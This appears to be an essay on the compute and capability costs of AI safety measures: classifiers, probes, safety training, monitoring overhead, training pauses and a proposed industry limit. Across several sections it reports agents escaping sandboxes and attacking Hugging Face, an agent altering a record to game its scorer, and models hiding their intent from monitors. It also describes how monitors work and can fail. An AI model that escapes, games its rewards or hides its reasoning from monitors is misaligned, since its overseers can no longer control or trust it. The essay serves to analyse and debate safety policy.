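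The largest reduction in computing power came from replacing the lightweight classifier with a probe. While a model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers. A probe estimates whether the conversation is harmful by adding up some of those numbers, using weights learned from examples. Because the main model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. The finished system uses about a fortieth as much computing power as the single compute-intensive classifier.

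These figures are consistent with the roughly 1 per cent overhead that Anthropic estimates for its Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, according to *Exstill*. If the original pair added 23.7 per cent, a classifier using 50 per cent more compute would add about 36 per cent, and a fortieth of that is 0.9 per cent. Refusals also fell, and in a trial on real traffic the new system flagged 0.05 per cent of conversations.

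*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 system for recognising objects in photographs, which used a quick test to reject most of the image and applied more careful tests only to the rest. OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower safety model should examine. The drawback, as *Exstill* points out, is that anything the fast check passes as safe never reaches the slower one.

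Anthropic's tests showed no sign that this made the system weaker. People paid to attack the original version found about 19 serious gaps per million attempts, compared with about nine per million both in the version with one compute-heavy classifier and in the version that added a lighter one. These rates are rough because they rest on only 13, two and five gaps respectively. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got the finished system to answer all eight test questions in full detail. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they all concerned weapons of mass destruction, so the 1 per cent overhead protects against misuse in that field, not misuse in general.

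### What safety training does to reasoning

A third approach is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place, so it is closer to alignment than to containment. The training takes very little compute but may make the model less capable.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied this effect in reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought. They mainly tested s1.1-32B, an open-weight model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary model to reason. They gave it five rounds of training on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable responses, using one of two datasets. Responses in DirectRefusal contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain, which another team had published, contain long chains of thought. They then measured the model's accuracy on three tests of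 mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning model trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the DirectRefusal dataset nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points. Each took at most 15 minutes on eight chips, so the drawback was almost entirely lost ability rather than computing power.

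The size of the loss varied a lot between models. With SafeChain, a second model, DeepSeek32B, lost only 1 point on the science test, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly. All three models came from the same ordinary model. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 questions, which makes the averages less certain. The method was also crude, since the researchers added safety training at the end and included no reasoning problems to maintain the model's reasoning ability.

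Other results suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. The researchers who made SafeChain had instead reported that reasoning improved on some tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that better methods reduce the loss to a slight one. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several such methods, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter chains of thought in the safety examples give a better balance between safety and reasoning, although Huang and colleagues' shortest examples did the most damage. The method in *SAVeR²* (2026) is meant to make the model safer without reducing its general ability. It chooses examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for responses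 that a program can check.

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), researchers at Huawei compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. This shows that a model can be good at reasoning and still refuse harmful requests. The study doesn't rule out that safety training made those models less capable, because nobody can compare them with versions that didn't have it.

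### The costs side by side

The percentages in these studies measure different things, so a larger number doesn't always mean a larger cost.

| Measure | Reported cost | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data (O'Brien and colleagues) | 0.83% | Share of the compute used to train the model |
| The strictest version of that filter | 8.42% | Share of documents removed from the main training set |
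| Confining knowledge (Shilov and colleagues) | 5% | Training compute that would make up for the lost general performance |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | Up to 10% | Extra parameters in use, in some layers only |
| Original classifiers (*Constitutional Classifiers*) | 23.7% | Extra inference compute, relative to the main model |
| | 0.38 points | Rise in the share of conversations refused |
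| Cheaper classifiers (Cunningham and colleagues) | About 1% | Extra compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, by Anthropic's estimate |
| | 0.05% | Share of conversations flagged |
| Safety training (Huang and colleagues) | 7 or 31 points | Fall in average accuracy on three reasoning tests |

Developers train a model once but run it for as long as people use it. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to train a model and 300 to run it. Filtering the training data would use 0.83 units, and confining the knowledge would use 5. The original classifiers would use 71 units, and the more efficient ones about 3. Together, the data filter and the more efficient classifiers would use less than 4 units, about 1 per cent of the total.

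The objection that safety wastes computing power is therefore weak for these filters, although it had some merit for the original classifiers, whose overhead was similar to the 20 per cent that OpenAI reports for monitoring its agents. The more serious drawbacks are lost ability and refused requests, and averages can hide which users are most affected. For example, a filter for dangerous biology may often interfere with a virologist's work, though it will rarely affect a novelist.

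### Abilities with good and bad uses

The virologist's difficulty is hard to avoid because the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Removable modules help by letting a developer give different customers different abilities, but someone still has to decide whom to trust. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a wanted ability and an unwanted one overlap too much, it may be impossible to separate them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could filter sensitive knowledge out of it, then let trusted users connect it to a database containing that knowledge. This would take advantage of a weakness of filtered models, which is that they can still use whatever information someone gives them.

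O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic language from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it. A model doesn't need specialist knowledge to produce offensive text, and it may need training on some offensive text to recognise and avoid it.

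For the same reason, filtering would probably not have prevented the escapes of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled at finding flaws in software, and a company needs the same skill in an agent that repairs its software. Removing it would make the agents much less useful to defenders. The agents were also willing to go beyond their task, a tendency that is unlikely to come from any one set of documents. Filters are better at limiting what a person can learn from a model than what an agent might do by itself.

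### Models that anyone can retrain

Classifiers protect a model only while its developer controls the computers it runs on, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. But if a model lacks certain knowledge, every copy of it lacks that knowledge too, so a developer could remove the sensitive modules or reserved parameters before publishing a model and keep the full version for itself.

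Someone with enough data and compute can still teach the model what it lacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, 10,000 steps of retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, which O'Brien and colleagues concede is not much. Anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers think finding good training material may be the greater obstacle. The harmless texts and test questions they used come from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. They have not measured how much dangerous material a determined group would need.

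## OpenAI's 20 per cent monitoring overhead

Filters limit what people can learn from a model, but an agent that acts by itself also needs monitoring while it works. Other AI models do most of this monitoring, which also takes computing power. On 18 August 2026, four weeks after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI put its monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". This is the most useful figure for arguing that oversight wastes compute, because it is large and a leading developer published it about its own work.

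### What the estimate covers

The August rules require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in an evaluation. For Astra, a more capable model, they require monitoring of all inference with tools. They do not cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text without using tools.

In OpenAI's system, as in Anthropic's newer filters, small classifiers check a model's internal activity first and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems. OpenAI's larger systems read the model's reasoning and actions. The system had four layers by late October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). For its most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents, OpenAI now skips the small classifiers and goes straight to an AI reviewer, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans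 To Stop AI Agents* explains. Such differences may partly explain why, by OpenAI's account, the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work.

OpenAI's 20 per cent estimate is relative to the inference it monitors, and much of a computing cluster may be doing other work. Some reports overstated the estimate, such as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, which described OpenAI as dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to policing other AI systems. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, the monitors would use 20 units of compute for every 100 units of other work, or a sixth of the total. Outsiders cannot work out the true share because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not say how much of its compute it monitors.

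An OpenAI spokesperson described the monitoring as an internal research cost that the company would not pass on to customers. If a researcher's agents use $600 of inference a day, monitoring them at the 20 per cent rate would cost another $120. Customers could still lose out indirectly if the monitors ran on chips that would otherwise have served them.

The estimate is from August. By 18 November OpenAI had extended its monitoring to most internal and external deployments of its frontier models, including every internal deployment that uses tools, so the monitored share of its compute has probably risen. Anthropic's figure of about 1 per cent is for classifiers that do a different job. They screen conversations for help with weapons, while OpenAI's monitors follow agents through long tasks and look for many kinds of misbehaviour.

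### How long a delay it causes

Suppose that monitored inference makes up 40 per cent of the useful work on OpenAI's chips. For every 100 units of useful work, OpenAI monitors 40, and monitoring them uses a fifth as much compute, or 8 units. The company then needs 108 units of compute to do 100 units of useful work. If it can't get more chips, its useful compute falls to 1/1.08, or 92.6 per cent, of what it would otherwise be.

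The slower the company's compute is growing, the more time this loses. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes ln(1.08)/ln(5) years, or about 17 days, to grow by 8 per cent. On any given date, the company therefore has the useful compute it would have had about 17 days earlier without monitoring. If it monitored everything, the lag would be about 41 days.

| Share of useful work monitored | Useful compute left | Lag if compute grows fivefold a year | Threefold | Twofold |
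|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.0% | 4 days | 7 days | 10 days |
| 40% | 92.6% | 17 days | 26 days | 41 days |
| 100% | 83.3% | 41 days | 61 days | 96 days |

As long as the overhead stays at the same percentage, the company loses this time only once. If its total compute grows from 100 to 500 to 2,500 units over two years, its useful compute grows from 92.6 to 463 to 2,315 units. Both grow fivefold each year, so the delay does not get longer.

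In the earlier break-even example, a year's delay was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.76 percentage points. On the same assumptions, a reduction of 0.04 points would more than justify the 17-day lag. Nobody can measure whether monitoring achieves that, but the required reduction is small for anyone who thinks the danger is more than negligible.

These figures cover only chips, not the engineers who build the monitors or the hours that research is paused while someone investigates a false alarm.

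### When the delay keeps growing

The overhead might not stay constant. More capable models take on longer tasks, and a developer may need larger monitors to understand what those models are doing. Suppose the overhead starts at 8 per cent of all useful work and doubles every year. After four years it is 128 per cent, so the monitors use more compute than everything else. The lag has grown from 17 days to about six months, and useful compute has grown about 4.1-fold a year instead of fivefold. But the overhead can also fall, as it did when Anthropic cut that of its classifiers from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent.

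The lag would also grow if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI. OpenAI is moving in that direction. It says its median researcher went from modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 to daily use by mid-August. Suppose that the number of chips is fixed and that all progress comes from AI research, at a pace proportional to useful compute. With an 8 per cent overhead, every step then takes 8 per cent longer, and the lag grows by 29 days for each year's worth of progress. If the pace rises only with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, the lag grows by about 14 days.

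A rival that skipped monitoring would then pull steadily further ahead, so the complaint about waste is stronger here than in the simple case. But an unnoticed fault would also do more damage, because a model that had learned to cheat would be helping to build its successor.

### The monitorability tax

Developers can also spend computing power on oversight by using a model whose reasoning is easier to follow. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict something of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating. Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed ways to measure it in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises their results. In almost every setting they tested, a monitor that read a model's chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only its actions and answers.

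The researchers trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and coding. They then varied how long each model reasoned. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was generally easier to monitor. This is because a large model does more calculation for each token, so it can do more of its thinking in internal numbers that people can't read, while a small model has to write down more of its steps.

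The drawback is that the small model may use more compute to reach the same answer. As an invented example, suppose a large model uses 10 units of compute per token and needs 1,000 tokens, while a small one uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000. The small model uses 16,000 units instead of 10,000, or 60 per cent more. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax". It also uses the term for the slight loss of ability from spending the extra compute on a small model instead of letting the large one reason for longer.

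No one knows yet how large the overhead would be in commercial use. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. They tested the models on the same kinds of problem used in training, and did not count the extra time a user would have to wait.

Developers also have a strong incentive not to keep a model's reasoning in words. Astra uses a design known as a looped Transformer, in which part of the network processes its own output several times before the model writes anything. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that in some studies such models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less compute. A developer that gave up those savings to keep its model's reasoning in words would use two to ten times as much compute, an increase far larger than the 20 per cent monitoring overhead.

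OpenAI's choice was less stark because it used looping in only part of Astra. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company had limited the technique so that people could still read the model's reasoning. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other developers copying the method and taking it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", though this doesn't show that looping was the cause. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the network's design.

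### Supervision and safety research

OpenAI had already promised 20 per cent of its compute to safety in 2023. It pledged that share of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to its new Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control superintelligent AI. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team's work who said it never received the compute. Quartz, relaying Kahn's article, said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and its budget never came close to the promised share. OODA Loop cited a team member who said OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. Both accounts depend on unnamed people. By the time they were published, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

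The 20 per cent of compute OpenAI promised in 2023 was for research into methods that might work on future systems, while the 20 per cent overhead in 2026 is the compute it uses to monitor present ones. The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it was a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023. If the company's compute grew fivefold a year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 4 per cent of the total after one year and less than 1 per cent after two.

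Monitoring is harder to cut back quietly than safety research. If a company's rules forbid certain training runs without monitors, its spending on monitors rises with the number of runs. Research isn't tied to training runs in this way, so a manager who is short of chips can postpone it without stopping anything else. On these accounts, the Superalignment team received far less compute than OpenAI had announced, which is some evidence against the worry that safety will take over a developer's computers.

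However, supervision can't replace research. A developer that put a lot of resources into monitors but none into improving them would still depend on its current methods after its models had become too advanced for those methods to work.

### Oversight that improves training

Compute spent on training doesn't always produce progress, though the argument that oversight wastes compute assumes it does. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how, after the July attack, staff used AI monitors to review the reasoning and actions in millions of past attempts at tasks. They found that training had sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one task, an agent was supposed to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and altered the record, and the scoring procedure rewarded it.

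OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks like this one, but its training runs are so large that it misses some. Rewarding an agent for cheating on these tasks uses compute to teach it a bad habit. The review found that cheating and serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents increased during training runs that contributed to the model behind the attack. If monitors had caught this at the time, staff could have repaired the tasks before the habits became established.

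The July agents also wasted compute themselves. Most already had the correct answers to their tasks but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scoring procedure would require more evidence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this work did not improve their scores. OpenAI then stopped all training and inference on the main model involved and on models derived from it, so the compute it had put into them had, at least for the time being, produced models that nobody could use.

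Suppose a training run uses 100 units of inference compute and monitoring it takes another 20. The monitoring saves compute overall if it has more than a one-in-five chance of preventing a repeat of the run. Failures that serious may well be rarer, so the savings probably offset only part of the overhead. Monitoring can also bring smaller benefits. An earlier OpenAI system found cases that staff would probably have missed, and the company improved its safeguards as a result, according to IT Brief Australia.

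In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers used one model to read the reasoning of other models and caught those models subverting the tests in coding tasks. When the researchers penalised the models for such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. A developer can use a monitor's findings to repair a faulty task, but if it trains the model to avoid setting off the monitor, the misbehaviour may continue undetected.

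### Whether the monitoring works

OpenAI tested its expanded system on recordings of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today. Under the new rules, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work. If they had followed those rules in July, they would have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape.

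The test is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved, so the system may do less well on an unfamiliar incident. Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour alongside METR, did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their investigation did not cover checking its claims, so the result rests on OpenAI's own account.

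The September escape is better evidence, because the monitors were running at the time and nobody knew what they would have to find. A person was reviewing the alert 18 minutes after the breach. In July, 11 days passed between the agents regaining access to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. But we can't tell from one success how often the system works. A monitor that missed half of all escapes would still have an even chance of catching the only one it faced. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its earlier system missed in everyday use.

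Detection is also of little use if nobody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the alert in June. The new rules are meant to prevent this by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to an alert. This could slow research, since harmless work will sometimes be stopped, but it makes the 20 per cent overhead more likely to provide some protection.

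Spending more compute on monitors seems to make them better. When Guan and colleagues compared monitors watching the same model, the larger and more capable ones generally did better, and reasoning monitors improved when they had longer to think. Asking the watched model follow-up questions about what it had done also helped. Since a developer can ask these afterwards, it can reserve the extra compute for suspicious cases. Monitors that could read the chain of thought improved faster with more compute than those that saw only actions and answers.

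### Reasoning that is becoming harder to read

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. In training, OpenAI rewards a model for its results but tries not to judge the reasoning behind them, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing" for several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages, so the private reasoning is harder to keep separate. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and they can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

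Research at Anthropic and elsewhere had already found that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent its motives or goals (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki told Fortune that OpenAI had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to lie in their reasoning.

Evidence from OpenAI has become less reassuring over the past year. In December 2025 its researchers found that reinforcement learning had not noticeably made models harder to monitor, though they had examined only two large training runs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that better pretraining and some design changes helped models reason without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what they write in one. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies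 for monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as developers scale models up.

If they are right, maintaining the same level of safety will probably take more compute. A developer might need larger monitors, more follow-up questions or a smaller model that writes out more of its reasoning, and the overhead would then rise as models become more capable. Pachocki thinks the problem may be solvable. He hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity, but nobody yet knows how well this will work on future models or how much compute it will need.

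Pachocki also expects progress in AI to be "increasingly bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". On this view, a developer with plenty of chips may still have to wait because it can't tell whether its next model is safe to train, and using compute for better monitors could let it start sooner. He adds that safety work and general progress are often hard to separate, since chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when developers built reasoning models. But monitoring is a bottleneck only for companies that hold back when they are unsure. A company willing to train its next model without that confidence would still see the monitors as pure overhead.

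## Training pauses and the proposal for a common limit

An alert from a monitor can stop a developer's work, and the developer then loses time as well as compute. OpenAI halted training of its newest models twice in 2026, and Anthropic suspended some of its own tests and training. Those pauses lasted weeks. In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit that could last much longer, because no developer would cross it until people could monitor the models beyond it.

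### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI began restricting its own research as soon as it traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. It stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the level at which OpenAI's own policy committed it to pausing development. Eleven days later it announced that it had also paused some RL training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

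| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | The attack on Hugging Face | Advanced models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Job by job, as each met new security controls |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | The attack and Astra's possible "Critical" ability | RL training of the latest models meant for release | After OpenAI had strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring |
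| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same | Its largest planned RL run | After smaller runs to test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | RL training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Without internet access, after engineers had repaired flaws in the new barriers |
| OpenAI, October | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests | The model's planned release | OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |
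| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Its discovery that Claude had broken into real systems during tests | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Under stricter rules for evaluations |

OpenAI gave the restart date of 28 August in a later post, *Path to Astra*. It is less clear how much stopped in September. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it resumed RL training and internal inference. Pretraining, which doesn't involve tools, may have continued throughout.

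During the September pause, OpenAI's agents carried out mock attacks on the company's new barriers. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Without the pause, OpenAI would have continued training behind barriers that its own models could get through.

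During the same pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a "safety case", before continuing any advanced RL run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI calls the proposal an aspiration, so it is not yet a fixed test that a run can fail.

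The withheld release inconvenienced customers only slightly. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the company wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. OpenAI had planned the release for October and released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a newer model.

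Anthropic at first suggested that it had no need to stop. It said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, twelve days after that article, Anthropic disclosed its own suspensions. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has since delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

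### What the pauses cost

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which lets people compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scored about 126, and GPT-6 Astra, released three and a half years later, scored 167. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. At the rate Epoch estimates, the best score would rise by just under one point (14 × 25/365) in those 25 days.

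This is an upper bound for those 25 days because it assumes that all progress stopped. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued some smaller training runs and evaluations in August. However, the hold on the largest run may have lasted longer than two weeks. If it began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, the two interruptions total 50 days, or nearly two points. OpenAI also says the engineering work brought "great cost and delays", some of which would have slowed research outside the pauses.

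Whether a point matters depends on how close the nearest rival is. Microsoft's results allow a rough comparison. In November it reported that its newest base model (a model fresh from pretraining) was about as good as the one underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already testing in July. If Microsoft had only just finished its model, it was at least four months behind, and a 25-day pause would use up about a fifth of OpenAI's lead. Anthropic is a closer competitor, but it has not published the same measurement.

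Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it used the chips in the meantime. The company moved safety and alignment work to its new environments first, and its mock attacks also needed computing power. It could have lent other chips to customers. In Gan's reference case, half of a laboratory's compute goes to capability research, so even if all the chips for that research had stood idle for 25 days, the laboratory would have lost about 3.4 per cent of a year's total compute. On the assumptions of the break-even example, a 25-day delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points.

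### Why no developer wants to slow down alone

A company with a lead of several months can tolerate a pause of a few weeks. A pause until researchers invent a better way to monitor AI might last years, and a company that paused alone for that long could lose its place in the industry. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable to control, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites Anthropic's objection to a single developer pausing alone.

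The numbers in this table are invented. They show how much two developers, A and B, might value each outcome.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A and B each do best if both slow down, because they keep their positions and face less danger. The worst outcome for either is to slow down alone, losing customers while the rival's model remains just as dangerous. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should therefore slow down only if p is more than one half.

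Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a harder problem. Suppose two developers get 3 each if both put safety first and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

In the first version, which game theorists call a stag hunt, each developer would slow down if it had good evidence that the other was doing so, and outside inspectors could provide that evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, evidence isn't enough, and somebody has to penalize racing. A fine worth 2 would reduce the payoff from racing from 4 or 1 to 2 or −1, making slowing down the better choice whatever the other developer does.

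More rivals make trust harder. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) lists four rivals that would have to agree with OpenAI: Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping its word, there would be only a 41 per cent chance that all four did. If a single defector is enough to spoil the agreement, 41 per cent is too low for OpenAI to slow down in the stag hunt.

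### The open letter and Amodei's essay

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the United States government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories, who include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, say that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Axios reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped with the wording. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

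Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wants developers to improve their models' abilities more slowly, but adds that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous*, 2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

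The first step addresses the problem of trust. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI had signed agreements by November with four evaluators, including METR, which will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. If rivals believed METR's reports, they would have better evidence of what OpenAI was doing. However, the essay does not bind Anthropic to any particular pace. In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

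Jakub Pachocki made a similar appeal on 6 September in his essay *An Alien Mind*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports that he wanted voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards. He thought the strongest argument against slowing down was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI, for example by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Pachocki accepts this argument but will not treat it as an excuse for recklessness. His answer leaves open how a developer should decide which future models it needs for defence and which it can do without.

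### How perplexity measures a model

An agreement to slow down needs a way to measure how far each developer has advanced. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. He argues that pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence and that later stages mainly put it to use.

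Researchers calculate perplexity from the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The typical probability is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.4. Perplexity is 1 divided by 0.4, or 2.5, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely options. OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is about 0.92 here. Lower values are better.

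OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the values that OpenAI associates with new abilities. The second column here converts these values into the typical probability of the correct token.

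| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 can hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 can make good use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model starts answering long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further new abilities that OpenAI cannot yet name |

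The improvements look small because they are averages per token, but they compound over a passage. A model at 0.76 assigns the correct 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does (e^(0.15 × 100) ≈ 3.3 million).

Measuring training compute instead would not show how much more developers keep getting from the same compute. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus thinks these efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration. Perplexity reflects them, and would also reflect improvements that AI systems discover by themselves. That matters to Pachocki because he thinks such improvements could arrive in large numbers "as soon as 2027". OpenAI's score improved steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

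### What the limit would require

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to go past it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The industry would then set another limit and another condition.

*OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that he gave neither a number nor a date for the first limit. He also did not say who would check that a developer had met the condition. These gaps are understandable in an opening proposal, but they leave out the hardest part of the negotiation. A limit at 0.75 would affect OpenAI almost at once, whereas a limit at 0.60 might change nothing for years.

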